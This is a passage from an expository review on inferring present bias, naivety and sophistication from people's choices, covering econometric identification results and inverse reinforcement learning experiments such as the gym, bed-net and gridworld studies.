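Abbring and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices by a million people over three periods, with six states, β = 0.80 and δ = 0.50. Given the exact choice probabilities, the method recovered both β and δ. They then drew 100 data sets with sampling error. The estimates spread along the curve β = 0.40/δ, so the product βδ was fairly accurate in each data set, but β and δ separately were not. An exponential model fitted to the simulated choices gave a discount factor of 0.40, equal to the true βδ.

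β and δ are interchangeable in every term of the equations except the one for how a choice in the first period affects prospects in the third. In a finite sample, that term tends to move together with the others. Most studies also have far fewer than a million people.

Two people who share a product can nevertheless want very different things. Both people in this table have βδ = 0.665.

| | β = 0.70, δ = 0.95 | β = 0.95, δ = 0.70 |
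|---|---|---|
| Weight on a reward one period away | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Two periods away | 0.632 | 0.466 |
| Three periods away | 0.600 | 0.326 |

The first person is patient when she plans but strongly present-biased when she acts. The second is impatient at all times and barely present-biased. If a researcher fitted an exponential model and got a discount factor of 0.665 for both, it would be roughly right for the second person's plans but far too low for the first's. When both dates are in the future, the first person would wait one more period for a reward that grew by a little over 5%, but the model implies she would need it to grow by 50%.

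This may have happened with margarine purchases. Daljord, Dubé and Kong had analysed the same purchases with an exponential model and estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41, which would reduce the value of anything four weeks away to less than 3%. If 0.41 is βδ, shoppers may discount each week after the first much less. Abbring and colleagues report that β and δ were hard to separate here too, but the public version of their paper omits the estimates because the data are proprietary.

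A preference reversal would separate the two people in the table far more easily. Suppose each can choose between 100 on one date and 120 one period later. If the 100 is available immediately, both take it, because 120 × 0.665 is about 80. If they decide one period ahead, the first person compares 100 with 120 × 0.95 = 114 and chooses the 120, while the second compares 100 with 120 × 0.70 = 84 and still chooses the 100. The second person would reverse only if the later reward were between about 143 and 150.

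Exclusion restrictions detect preference reversals only indirectly. With β fixed at 1, one equation determines δ and the utilities, and the other provides a test of them. If the second equation does not hold, allowing β to fall below 1 may make it hold. Abbring and colleagues therefore recommend looking for data that bear more directly on reversals, such as choices in which people restrict their own later options.

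### Deadlines and terminal actions

Other researchers have used changes in behavior as a final period approaches. If an action always has the same utility, a person who acts differently in the same state near the end must be responding to the change in her future. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) uses this to derive unique values of β and δ. The method assumes that the person is sophisticated and knows the true transition probabilities, that her utilities do not change over time, and that her random tastes follow the extreme value distribution. If there are J states, the researcher must also know J − 1 pairs of actions or states with equal utility and observe at least 3J − 1 periods. The data must vary enough for the equations to be independent.

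In the proof, Tsubota treats the log ratio of two choice probabilities as the difference in value between two actions. This holds only when both actions are in the same state, but the assumptions also allow actions in different states. Tsubota also proposes adding a second state variable, such as GDP, to reduce the number of periods required, from eight to four in a case with three states. But this version relies on the assumption that the extra variable has no effect on choices, so the additional equations repeat the original ones and can't make up for the missing periods.

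Tsubota's simulations use maximum likelihood, so they don't rely on these equations, but they show the same weakness as the margarine method. With 9,000 people, 16 periods, β = 0.85 and δ = 0.9, the standard error was 0.011 for a utility parameter with a true value of 0.5, but about 0.16 for both β and δ. An estimate one standard error too high would therefore put β at about 1.

Some decisions include a terminal action, such as buying a solar panel or leaving school for good, after which the person has no more choices in that problem. Daljord, Nekipelov and Park (2019), in *Comments on "Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of a Finite Horizon Dynamic Discrete Choice Model …"*, set the utility of this action to zero. We can then calculate how much a person values having the choice from the probability that she takes the terminal action. If she takes it 20% of the time, the choice is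 worth −log 0.2 = 1.6 to her, and if she takes it 5% of the time, it is worth 3.0.

The researcher can therefore calculate what the choice will be worth to each of her future selves. Comparing two periods in which the other actions have the same utility, the researcher regresses the change in her log odds on the changes in these future values. For an exponential discounter, only the value one period ahead matters, because it already includes everything later, discounted as she would wish. A present-biased person gives extra weight to later values, because her next self will undervalue them. For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the coefficient on the value τ periods ahead is βδ × (δ(1 − β))^(τ − 1). These are the coefficients for the two people with the same product:

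| Periods ahead | β = 0.70, δ = 0.95 | β = 0.95, δ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.001 |

The method doesn't assume a shape for the discount function, so the researcher can test whether it is exponential, quasi-hyperbolic or something else. But Daljord and colleagues do assume that the person is sophisticated, that the data run to the final period, and that values at different distances vary independently enough for the regression to separate them.

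*Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting Using a Terminating Action* (Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao, 2023) relaxes some of these conditions for quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If utilities don't change, choices in the last three periods are enough to determine β and δ, whether the model treats the person as sophisticated or as naive. Choices in the final period identify differences in utility, and choices in the two periods before it identify the discounting. For a sophisticated person, any four consecutive periods are enough. Wang and colleagues also avoid setting the utility of a reference action to zero.

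Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, come closer to using reversals. They study sophisticated people whose available options depend on what they did before. Their method requires one action that is permanent once chosen and another that commits the person to that action after a delay. The researcher can then separate β from δ by comparing how often she picks the delayed version after different histories, provided her past choices affect her options for at least three periods. If they affect her options for only two periods, the researcher can again recover only βδ.

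### What the timing of one task reveals

*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that present bias can't be inferred solely from people completing tasks near a deadline, such as filing taxes or paying a fine on the last day. Some researchers have used such timing as a sign of present bias. In the paper's model, a person has a fixed number of periods to complete a task, and the net benefit of doing it is a fresh random draw each period from the same distribution, which she knows but the researcher doesn't. She may wait because she is present-biased, or because tomorrow might be more convenient.

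In this model, a person who hasn't yet done the task becomes more likely to do it as the deadline approaches, whether or not she has present bias. Conversely, for any such rising pattern and almost any β and δ, some distribution of benefits explains the pattern exactly, whether she is sophisticated or naive.

For example, suppose an agent has two days to do a task and receives a penalty of 10 on the third day if the task is not done. The task takes low effort on half of all days, medium effort on a quarter and high effort on a quarter, and δ = 1.

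| | Low | Medium | High | Does it on day 1 | Does it on day 2 if not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 50% | 75% |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 50% | 75% |

On day 2, the time-consistent person does the task unless the effort is 12, which is more than the penalty. Her expected loss from waiting on day 1 is therefore 5.5, so she does the task that day only if the effort is 2. The present-biased person feels the penalty as 5 on day 2 and also does the task unless the effort is 12. On day 1, her expected loss from waiting is 4, which feels like 2, so she does the task only if the effort is 1. Her choices here are the same whether she is naive or sophisticated.

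Researchers usually choose a family of distributions for the benefits in advance, and Heidhues and Strack show that this choice can determine the estimate of β. They simulated a time-consistent person (β = 1) with five periods and uniformly distributed benefits. They gave an analyst her exact completion probabilities, the true δ, and the mean and standard deviation of the benefits. The analyst's estimate of β was 1 with the correct distribution, about 0.82 with a normal distribution, 0.76 with a logistic one and 0.57 with an extreme value one. The normal distribution fitted so well that nothing would have alerted the analyst to the mistake. Longer records don't necessarily help, because in a variant with a present-biased person, the estimates moved further from the truth as the number of periods grew.

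This result matters for IRL because softmax choice between two options implies the logistic distribution. Tsubota, Daljord and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all reach their positive results by assuming that they know the distribution of the random tastes. Similarly, Evans and colleagues' learner could draw conclusions from a delayed task because it assumed that the work was equally unpleasant every day, apart from softmax noise.

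Heidhues and Strack found that it helps to know how much the person would pay, at each date, to keep the chance of doing the task later. This amount should fall quickly as the deadline approaches if she is waiting for a convenient day, and more slowly if present bias explains the delay. Their test assumes that she is sophisticated and that her utility rises in proportion to money. For a time-consistent person with five periods in which to do the task, the test allowed any β between 0.82 and 1.28, even with δ correctly fixed at 1. With twenty periods, it narrowed β to a small range, but only if the analyst already knew δ. Otherwise, even a β of 0.84 remained possible.

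### An IRL method with a different clock

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) proposes an IRL method that infers the discount function. The method avoids the non-identification problem by taking the rewards as given. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally, and that the learner knows how actions change the state and which family the discount function belongs to (hyperbolic in the experiments). The data are the times and states at which the agent switches actions. When it switches, the two actions must be equally good, so the method looks for discount parameters that make their values equal.

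Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent either spends its income or puts it in a bank account that pays interest. In the other, it moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a larger one further off. They added noise to the switching times and computed the method's error over a grid of parameter values. The error was low near the true parameters and mostly decreased towards them. This is evidence that the method can recover an agent's discounting when the learner already knows the agent's rewards. They have not yet applied it to people.

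The agent also discounts for a different reason than present bias. Schultheis and colleagues model a task that may end at any moment, with a constant risk that the agent doesn't know. A reward t days away is worth its size times the probability that the task will last that long. If the agent knew the risk, this probability would fall exponentially. Because it doesn't, it averages over fast and slow exponential curves. The fast ones soon drop to almost nothing, so the average falls steeply at first and then flattens out. If the agent's beliefs about the risk follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, the average is exactly 1/(1 + t/b)^a. With a = 1, this is the hyperbolic curve with k = 1/b.

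As in Ericson and Laibson's example of a doubtful promise, the agent lowers its estimate of the risk as time passes. It measures delays from the start of the task rather than from each decision. If S(t) is the weight the agent gives at the start to a reward on day t, then on day t it gives a reward on a later day τ the weight S(τ)/S(t). These weights are proportional to the original ones, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for keeping a plan.

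In the earlier choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31, with k = 1, both this agent and a naive one prefer the 110 at the start. On day 30, the naive agent measures delays from that day and takes the 100, while Schultheis and colleagues' agent compares 100 with 110 × 31/32, about 107, and waits as planned. In the simulations, their agent switches from spending to investing, which Schultheis and colleagues call a preference reversal, but it intended from the start to invest once the risk seemed low enough.

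Present-biased people and people who are unsure whether a reward will arrive can give the same answers to questions asked on a single day. Abbring and colleagues cite Richard Thaler's example of people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Either kind of person might answer this way. To tell which kind someone is, a researcher could come back in a year and ask her again about the same two dates. If only the uncertain risk had made her impatient, she would still choose to wait for the two apples.

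## Telling naive from sophisticated agents

Most of the methods in the last section assume that people foresee their own present bias. It is hard to infer from someone's actions whether she does, because foresight affects only some of them. In a problem with a last period, only the choices before her last two require her to predict how a later self will weigh the present against the future, so only those can reveal β̂, the present bias she expects to have.

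Even then, her forecast may not change what she does, as with the savers with logarithmic utility. When it does, other explanations may fit her behavior equally well. In the gym example, the sophisticated agent goes straight home, but so does anyone who gets nothing out of exercise.

### A binding contract

Suppose that when the agent in the gym example buys the membership, it can pay an extra c for a contract that binds it to exercise. As before, the sophisticated agent signs for any c below 1, and the naive agent won't pay anything. A time-consistent agent with the same rewards also refuses, correctly, since it will exercise without the contract. The naive and time-consistent agents therefore behave differently only at the next step, when the naive agent goes home and the time-consistent agent exercises.

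The table adds two time-consistent agents with different rewards: one that gets no benefit from exercise, and the card-lover from the earlier example, who enjoys owning a membership.

| Agent | Signs at c = 0.5 | Without the contract | Expects to exercise if it has a membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Yes | Goes straight home | No |
| Naive | No | Buys, then goes home | Yes |
| Time-consistent | No | Buys and exercises | Yes |
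| No benefit from exercise | No | Goes straight home | No |
| Card-lover | No | Buys, then goes home | No |

The offer distinguishes the sophisticated agent from the one that gets no benefit, but not the naive agent from the card-lover, since both refuse it and act alike afterwards. Asking those two what they expect to do would tell them apart.

The price an agent would pay for the contract can also reveal rewards that its ordinary choices leave undetermined. If the learner knows that going home is worth 0 and buying a membership −1, a sophisticated agent's usual behaviour fits any enjoyment e, provided the effort changes to match. The most such an agent would pay for the contract is e/12 − 1.5. This is 1 if e is 30 and 0.5 if e is 24, and an agent with e below 18 wouldn't sign even for free. Beth made a similar commitment when she walked extra steps to avoid the donut shop.

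Refusing a commitment helps distinguish naive from sophisticated agents only if a sophisticated agent would want that commitment. Heidhues and Strack proved that if the payoff from doing a task is a fresh draw from the same distribution each period, no quasi-hyperbolic discounter will pay for an earlier deadline. In their two-day example, a present-biased person has β = 0.5 and faces a penalty of 10 and an effort of 1, 4 or 12. If she is sophisticated, she expects a total loss of 2.5 with two days to do the task and 4 with only one. She will procrastinate a little with the later deadline, but the second day gives her another chance of drawing a low effort.

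Some students in experiments have nevertheless set themselves early deadlines. Heidhues and Strack conclude that these students either didn't discount quasi-hyperbolically or expected their circumstances to change.

Flexibility can also be worth more than commitment. Suppose the gym agent has a 10% chance of an injury that would raise the effort of exercise by 20. The contract would make it exercise even when injured, which lowers the value of signing by 0.1 × 20/2 = 1. A sophisticated agent would pay nothing for the contract, even though it knows exactly how it will behave.

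### Plans, predictions and actions

A more direct method is to ask the same person for a plan, a prediction and an action. Suppose she can do n unpleasant tasks for a wage of w each, paid at a later date. The tasks take n²/2 units of effort in total, and δ = 1. If she commits in advance, both the effort and the wage lie in the future, so β cancels out and she chooses n = w. On the day, she discounts only the wage, so she maximises βwn − n²/2 and chooses n = βw. If she is asked beforehand to predict that choice, she answers β̂w.

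If someone commits to 50 tasks at a wage of 50, predicts that she would choose 45 and then chooses 40, her β is 0.8 and her β̂ is 0.9. The researcher doesn't need to know how unpleasant she finds the tasks, because this affects all three task counts in the same proportion. The researcher does need to know how quickly the tasks become more unpleasant as she does more of them, and can estimate this by varying the wage.

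Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin collected choices and predictions of this kind in an experiment on unpleasant tasks. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2025) reports that this experiment and an earlier one by Augenblick and co-authors estimated an average β between 0.83 and 0.90. For the health-club members in the first section, we have predictions and actions but no plans. We can therefore see that the members were too optimistic, but we can't calculate β or β̂.

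Rewarding accurate predictions can distort the answers. Suppose a researcher offers the gym agent a bonus of 1.5, paid on the day, if it correctly predicts whether it will exercise. If it predicts that it will, exercising is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 that day, so it exercises. A sophisticated agent can use the bonus as a free commitment device, which makes it look time-consistent.

### Partial naivety in mammography decisions

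In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Fang and Wang (2008) tried to measure naivety from ordinary choices, without asking people for predictions. They asked why nearly a quarter of women go without a mammogram each year, although it is a very cost-effective way to detect breast cancer early. In their model, a mammogram imposes an immediate burden, mostly psychological and physical, but can reduce a woman's risk of death or bad health over the next two years.

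For their exclusion restriction, they assumed that having a mother who was still alive, or who had died after the age of 70, affected a woman's own health prospects but not how unpleasant she found the test.

This 2008 draft gave preliminary estimates of about 0.86 for β̂δ and 1.80 for β̂/β. A ratio above 1 means that women underestimated their future present bias. If neither β̂ nor δ exceeds 1, these estimates put β̂ between 0.86 and 1, and β between 0.48 and 0.56.

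The draft could estimate only these two combinations because of a shortcut in its formula for how a woman values the future. By the draft's own definitions, she uses β̂δ to predict her later choices and δ to value their consequences. The formula uses β̂δ for both, so δ never appears on its own. It matches the definitions only if she is fully naive.

In the published version, Fang and Wang (2015) claimed to identify β, β̂ and δ separately. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this claim is void and that its proof is incorrect and incomplete. Fang and Wang claimed "generic" identification but defined the term so loosely that it covers models whose parameters no data could determine.

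Adding β̂ as a third unknown raises the minimum number of exclusion restrictions from two to three, and even three may leave several solutions or a continuum of them.

The refutation doesn't settle whether the parameters can be identified. Abbring and colleagues think Fang and Wang's model may be identified, but their own method assumes sophistication and doesn't readily extend to naive people. The refutation also doesn't rule out the idea of using a variable that affects only future health. But without a valid proof, it is unclear how many other combinations of β, β̂ and δ would fit the mammography data equally well.

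### A test of foresight

Mahajan and colleagues found conditions under which choices over three periods reveal whether someone foresees her present bias. Their method first estimates βδ from the last two choices. It then assumes that she correctly predicted her second choice, and works out what δ would explain her first one. This δ is the same in every situation if the assumption is right, so if it varies, she mispredicted her second choice.

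For example, suppose a naive person has δ = 0.9 and βδ = 0.57. In period 2 she can exercise, at an effort of 2, for a benefit of 4 in period 3, and she has the usual random tastes. She exercises 57% of the time when period 2 arrives, but in period 1 she expects to do so 83% of the time. She therefore values the opportunity at 1.78, before discounting to period 1. A researcher who assumed that she expected the true 57% would need δ = 0.98 to explain this value. If the benefit were 8, the same assumption would require δ = 0.92. These two values of δ differ, so she isn't sophisticated.

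Putting a number on partial naivety is harder. Consider these two people:

| | β | β̂ | δ | Exercises | Expects to exercise | Value of the opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully naive | 0.63 | 1 | 0.90 | 57% | 83% | 1.78 |
| Nearly sophisticated | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 57% | 62% | 1.78 |

The second person discounts later rewards less but is less confident of earning them. Here the two differences cancel out, so both people would make the same choices in period 1. A benefit of 8 would distinguish them, because they would value the opportunity at 5.2 and 5.5. But Mahajan and colleagues proved only that the data narrow β, β̂ and δ to a set that can contain more than one combination. If the researcher already knows δ, the data determine β and β̂. Asking these people how often they expected to exercise would tell them apart at once.

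### Bed nets in Odisha

Mahajan and colleagues applied their approach to 566 households in rural Odisha, India, where a micro-lender sold insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. The nets needed fresh insecticide after six and twelve months. A household could buy a single net for 173 rupees and pay 15 for each re-treatment when it was due, or pay 203 for the net and both re-treatments. The second contract cost no more in total, and it removed the later temptation to save 15 rupees by skipping a re-treatment.

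About half the households bought nets, 141 with the basic contract and 146 with the prepaid one. After six months, owners had 92% of the prepaid nets re-treated but only 36% of the others. After twelve months, the figures were 84% and 19%. Owners of prepaid nets may have cared more about re-treatment, so the contract may not have caused the whole difference.

The exclusion restriction came from a survey. Respondents held up between zero and ten fingers to show how likely they thought an adult was to catch malaria with no net, an untreated net or a treated one. The researchers assumed that these beliefs affected only households' expectations about the future. They also asked respondents to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and treated a preference reversal as a rough signal of time inconsistency. About a quarter of the respondents showed at least one reversal.

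For this application, Mahajan and colleagues left out partial naivety and assumed that all households had the same δ. They estimated that 36% of households were time-consistent, 48% naive and 16% sophisticated. β was 0.06 for the naive households and 0.16 for the sophisticated ones, while δ was close to 1 over six months. On average, respondents expected a working man's malaria to cost 2,919 rupees. With β = 0.06, that would feel like about 175 rupees, roughly the price of a net.

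The split between naive and sophisticated households depends on a formula the researchers chose. It sets the shares of time-consistent, naive and sophisticated households at ψ², 2ψ(1 − ψ) and (1 − ψ)², where ψ is a single number for each value of the survey signal. If 36% of households are time-consistent, ψ is 0.6, so 48% must be naive and 16% sophisticated. The data therefore provide no separate evidence that naive households outnumbered sophisticated ones by three to one.

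The survey signal hardly changed the estimates either. The naive share was 48.0% among respondents without a reversal and 48.3% among those with one. The difference between the two values of β also depends on the assumption about δ. When Mahajan and colleagues let time-consistent households have a different δ from the others, β became 0.10 for naive households and 0.05 for sophisticated ones, reversing their order.

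Prepaying was a poor sign of sophistication. The model implies that about 9% of households that chose the prepaid contract were sophisticated, compared with 8% of those that chose the basic one. Mahajan and colleagues report that naive households demanded the prepaid contract more than sophisticated ones did, but the shares they estimate imply nearly equal take-up in the two groups.

They also tried assigning types by rule. Households with no reversal counted as time-consistent, those with a reversal and a prepaid contract as sophisticated, and the rest as naive. The estimated β was then almost 1 for both inconsistent groups, and the six-month discount factor δ fell to 0.08, so the same households seemed extremely impatient but hardly present-biased. An IRL system that labelled people by whether they bought commitments could make the same mistake.

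### Commitments that people buy by mistake

Mahajan and colleagues note that Carrera and co-authors, who offered gym attendance contracts in a US city, also found commitment products of limited use in predicting time inconsistency. People sometimes take up a commitment by mistake or because they feel pressured to accept.

A softmax model of choice shows how much such mistakes matter. Suppose the gym agents can go home, buy an ordinary membership, or buy one with the binding contract at c = 0.5. They expect to make no mistakes later. The table gives each agent's probability of signing the contract.

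| Agent | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | 55% | 81% |
| Naive | 31% | 18% |
| Time-consistent | 38% | 18% |

In a population with the shares estimated in Odisha, someone who signed would have a 24% chance of being sophisticated if α = 1, and a little under a 50% chance if α = 3. A learner should therefore treat a single purchase as weak evidence of sophistication, and repeated purchases at different prices as much stronger evidence. It could also check for mistakes by offering a contract that binds people to stay at home, which someone who wants to exercise more should refuse.

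Some people buy commitments on purpose but still underestimate their present bias. In Ericson and Laibson's exercise example, exercising is worth −2 on the day, so a penalty for napping works only if it is above 2. A person with β̂ = 0.7 expects exercising to be worth −0.4, so she thinks any penalty above 0.4 will get her to exercise. She might agree to a penalty of 1, then nap and pay it. Her purchase shows that she foresees some of her present bias, but the contract leaves her worse off than having none.

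Partial naivety may be common. Bai and co-authors offered commitment contracts for preventing hypertension in rural Punjab, and many people who chose one failed to comply with it. The researchers attributed this to partial naivety.

### What a learner could assume beforehand

A learner that can't run experiments needs a prior for β and β̂. Mahajan and colleagues collect earlier estimates of β, most of them from models in which everyone is the same type. The table lists these alongside their own estimates.

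| Setting | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Laboratory choices in Kenya | 0.90–0.92 |
| Unpleasant tasks, rich countries | 0.83–0.90 |
| Quitting smoking | 0.67 |
| Gym attendance, US city | 0.55 |
| Job search, low-wage US workers | 0.40 |
| Preventing hypertension, Punjab | 0.365 |
| Bed nets, Odisha | 0.06 (naive), 0.16 (sophisticated) |

The lower figures come from models of everyday decisions, where anything else that discourages people can look like present bias if the model leaves it out. When Mahajan and colleagues removed the differences between households from their model, both values of β fell to 0.01. This is a reason to distrust the lowest estimates, though temptation may also be stronger outside the laboratory.

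For short, unpleasant tasks, a learner could reasonably centre its prior for β on about 0.85. For health or job search, it should spread the prior widely, perhaps from 0.3 to 1. It also needs a prior over how β varies between people, because an average of 0.85 could mean that everyone has β = 0.85, or that a third of people have β = 0.55 and the rest have no present bias.

There is less evidence on β̂. In the Punjab study, people's perceived β was on average more than twice the true 0.365, so above 0.73. The mammography estimates, if we accept them, put β̂ at 0.86 or more. Both suggest people foresee less than half of their present bias. A learner could draw β first, then draw β̂ from between β and 1, with more weight towards 1. It should keep some weight on full sophistication, because a few averages can't rule it out for any particular person.

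### Patient people with poor foresight

People's weak demand for commitment may be unrelated to how well they know themselves. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) point out that markets offer few products that serve only as commitment devices, and that people in most experiments will pay little or nothing for commitment. They propose a model in which people without present bias still reverse their preferences and don't want commitment.

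Their agent is perfectly patient but can't judge future rewards accurately. When it imagines a reward t days away, its estimate has a random error with variance proportional to t. It combines this estimate with its prior belief about rewards of that kind. If the prior has a mean of zero, the agent will on average judge a reward of u to be worth u/(1 + kt), where k is the variance that each day adds to the error, divided by the variance of the prior. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, although the agent gives every day equal weight.

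Suppose the agent can have 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31, and that both variances are 100², so k = 1. From 30 days away, its judgements on average match those of the hyperbolic discounter in the first section and favour the 110, but they are so noisy that it prefers the 110 only 50.3% of the time. On day 30, the agent knows the value of the 100 exactly but underestimates the 110 on average, so it takes the 100 about 82% of the time.

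A sophisticated discounter would want to prevent this switch, but Gabaix and Laibson's agent wouldn't, because it expects to have better information on day 30 than it does now. Like a naive discounter, it reverses its choices and refuses to commit, so a learner that observed only reversals and commitment decisions couldn't tell the two apart.

Better information about a later reward should make Gabaix and Laibson's agent more patient, but it won't change the choices of a naive discounter who already knows how good the reward is. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people divided unpleasant work between now and later, and chose more patiently if they first had an hour to think about it. They also cite a study of monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting when the same trade-off took the form of foraging.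 Neither result rules out present bias. In the first experiment, for instance, temptation might also fade during the hour. Gabaix and Laibson accept that present bias can exist alongside poor foresight.

People's predictions about themselves offer another test. An agent that uses Bayes' rule with an accurate prior will sometimes mispredict its own choices, but its errors should balance out over the situations the prior covers, whereas a naive discounter's errors are all in the same direction. The health-club members overestimated their attendance on average, which fits the naive model better.

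## What errors a wrong model of the planner causes

When it is unclear whether someone is naive, sophisticated or short-sighted, a learner might try to infer her whole way of planning from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this can't work without further assumptions. For any behaviour, one can define a planner that produces it whatever the rewards are. That planner explains the behaviour perfectly when paired with any reward function, so the behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

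Preferring simple explanations doesn't help a learner identify the planner. A smoker's behavior can be explained by saying that she likes each action she takes and never looks ahead, or that she dislikes each action and always picks the worst one. Both explanations are shorter than one in which she wants to quit, discounts hyperbolically and mispredicts her future choices. Watching her in more environments may not identify the planner either. The learner must therefore either assume a planner, as Evans and colleagues' Bayesian learner did by considering only a few types, or learn one under restrictions.

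### Assuming a planner and learning one

Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2019, using simulated demonstrators on random 14×14 grids with a reward or penalty on seven squares. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid. The researchers scored a method by planning optimally for the rewards it inferred and measuring the true reward the plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum.

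One method used an exact planning algorithm and assumed that demonstrators planned optimally. Another learned the planner by training a neural network to reproduce the demonstrators' choices on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then used the network to infer the rewards on the other 1,000. A comparison method trained the same kind of network on simulated softmax agents without any bias, so that the network allowed for noise but not for present bias.

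| Demonstrator | Exact planner, assumes optimality | Network, assumes noise but no bias | Network, learned from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 98.1% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Naive | 96.1% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| Sophisticated | 96.7% | 77.1% | 91.8% |
| Unbiased and noisy | 8.7% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Naive and noisy | 47.7% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Sophisticated and noisy | 48.0% | 74.5% | 98.8% |

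When demonstrators made no random errors, ignoring their present bias lowered the exact planner's score by at most two percentage points. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because most of the score depends on finding the best square. If a demonstrator eventually gets there, a learner that assumes optimality can identify the square, and a plan that goes there and stays will do well. Short-sighted demonstrators may never head for the best square because it lies beyond their planning horizon. The exact planner's score fell to 87.5% with these demonstrators, which fits this explanation.

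The grids are therefore a lenient test of ignoring present bias. A naive gym member never gets to the gym, which is her equivalent of the best square, so a learner that assumes she ended up where she wanted to be will infer that she prefers staying home.

The exact planner did so badly with noisy demonstrators because it assumed that people never choose at random. Its score was lowest, at 8.7%, when those demonstrators had no present bias, so present bias doesn't explain the failure. Comparing the two networks gives a better estimate of how much ignoring present bias lowers the score. They did about equally well with noisy, unbiased demonstrators, but the network that had learned how the demonstrators plan scored 21 points higher with noisy naive ones and 24 points higher with noisy sophisticated ones.

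However, that network was given the true rewards for seven-eighths of the demonstrations, and nobody has such data for real people. Shah and colleagues also tried a version without known rewards, which started from an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. It scored 75.8% with noisy naive demonstrators and 77.0% with noisy sophisticated ones, about the same as assuming noise alone. The networks were also imprecise. With unbiased, noiseless demonstrators, replacing the exact planner with a learned one lowered the score by 11 points, far more than ignoring present bias had.

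When Shah and colleagues also removed the optimal starting point, the result illustrated Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. On new grids, the network predicted 71% of the noiseless naive demonstrators' moves, more than any other method, but planning with its inferred rewards achieved only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Planning with the rewards inferred using the exact planner achieved 96.1%, but that planner predicted only 25% of the moves, partly because several moves are often equally good. Choosing a planner by how well it predicted behaviour would therefore have favoured the network, despite its poor inferred rewards.

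Steinhardt and Evans had warned of this kind of failure in a 2017 essay. Machine learning is good at predicting what it observes, but it can still be wrong about quantities it never observes, such as a person's rewards. They also pointed out that parts of the model other than the planner can be wrong. For example, data that cover only a short time for each person may leave out the later benefits that explain her current actions.

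### When inference is worse than none

A wrong model of the planner can make a learner's beliefs about the reward function less accurate than they were at the start. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases in 20 small random decision problems. Each problem had 64 possible reward functions, and a Bayesian learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour. If the learner wrongly assumed that a biased person was rational apart from softmax noise, it could give the true reward function less probability than it had before observing any behaviour.

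In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid with two rewards sees only the nearer one and walks to it. A learner that assumes she can see both will infer that the nearer reward is worth about as much as the farther one, or more, even if it is worth far less. The learner becomes more confident in this mistake each time it watches her repeat the trip.

Chan and colleagues found that the learner didn't need an exact model. In many cases, it did better than a noise-only learner if it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It also did better than the noise-only learner when it confused a limited planning horizon with a low discount factor, both forms of short-sightedness. This is encouraging for cases where someone's β or k is uncertain, but the experiments didn't test a learner that mistakes a naive person for a sophisticated one.

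A bias that the learner models correctly can make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues considered four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner's probability for the true one stayed at about 25%. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so watching them raised that probability to about 50%.

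Noise in choices can also reveal how strong a preference is. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 or by 10. A softmax chooser with α = 1 takes it 73% of the time when it is better by 1 and almost always when it is better by 10. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems, perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about which of the possible reward functions is true, while softmax behaviour identifies it completely.

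These experiments say less about hyperbolic discounting than they might seem to. Chan and colleagues do include an agent that they call hyperbolic, but it computes the value of a state from that of the next state, s′, as follows:

V(s) = max over a of E[(r + V(s′))/(1 + kV(s′))]

The discount depends on the size of the future value, not on its delay. A single reward r is worth r/(1 + ktr) from t steps away. The agent therefore prefers a reward of 110 to a reward of 100 one day earlier if k is below 1/100 − 1/110, or about 0.0009, however far away the two rewards are. It never reverses this preference, so it has no reversal to foresee or overlook and is neither naive nor sophisticated in the sense used here.

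Their agent with a limited planning horizon is closer to a naive agent because it keeps revising its plans, as does the agent with a planning bound in Evans and colleagues' online book.

### How much harm a small error can do

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferred rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two results on this question, one discouraging and one encouraging.

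When actions are continuous, a learner can infer badly wrong rewards even if its model differs from the person's behaviour by an arbitrarily small amount in every state. But the proof relies on a very unusual case, in which the person departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

If the model is also strongly log-concave, the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most a fixed multiple of the average difference between the model and the person's behaviour. Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere as the reward parameters change.

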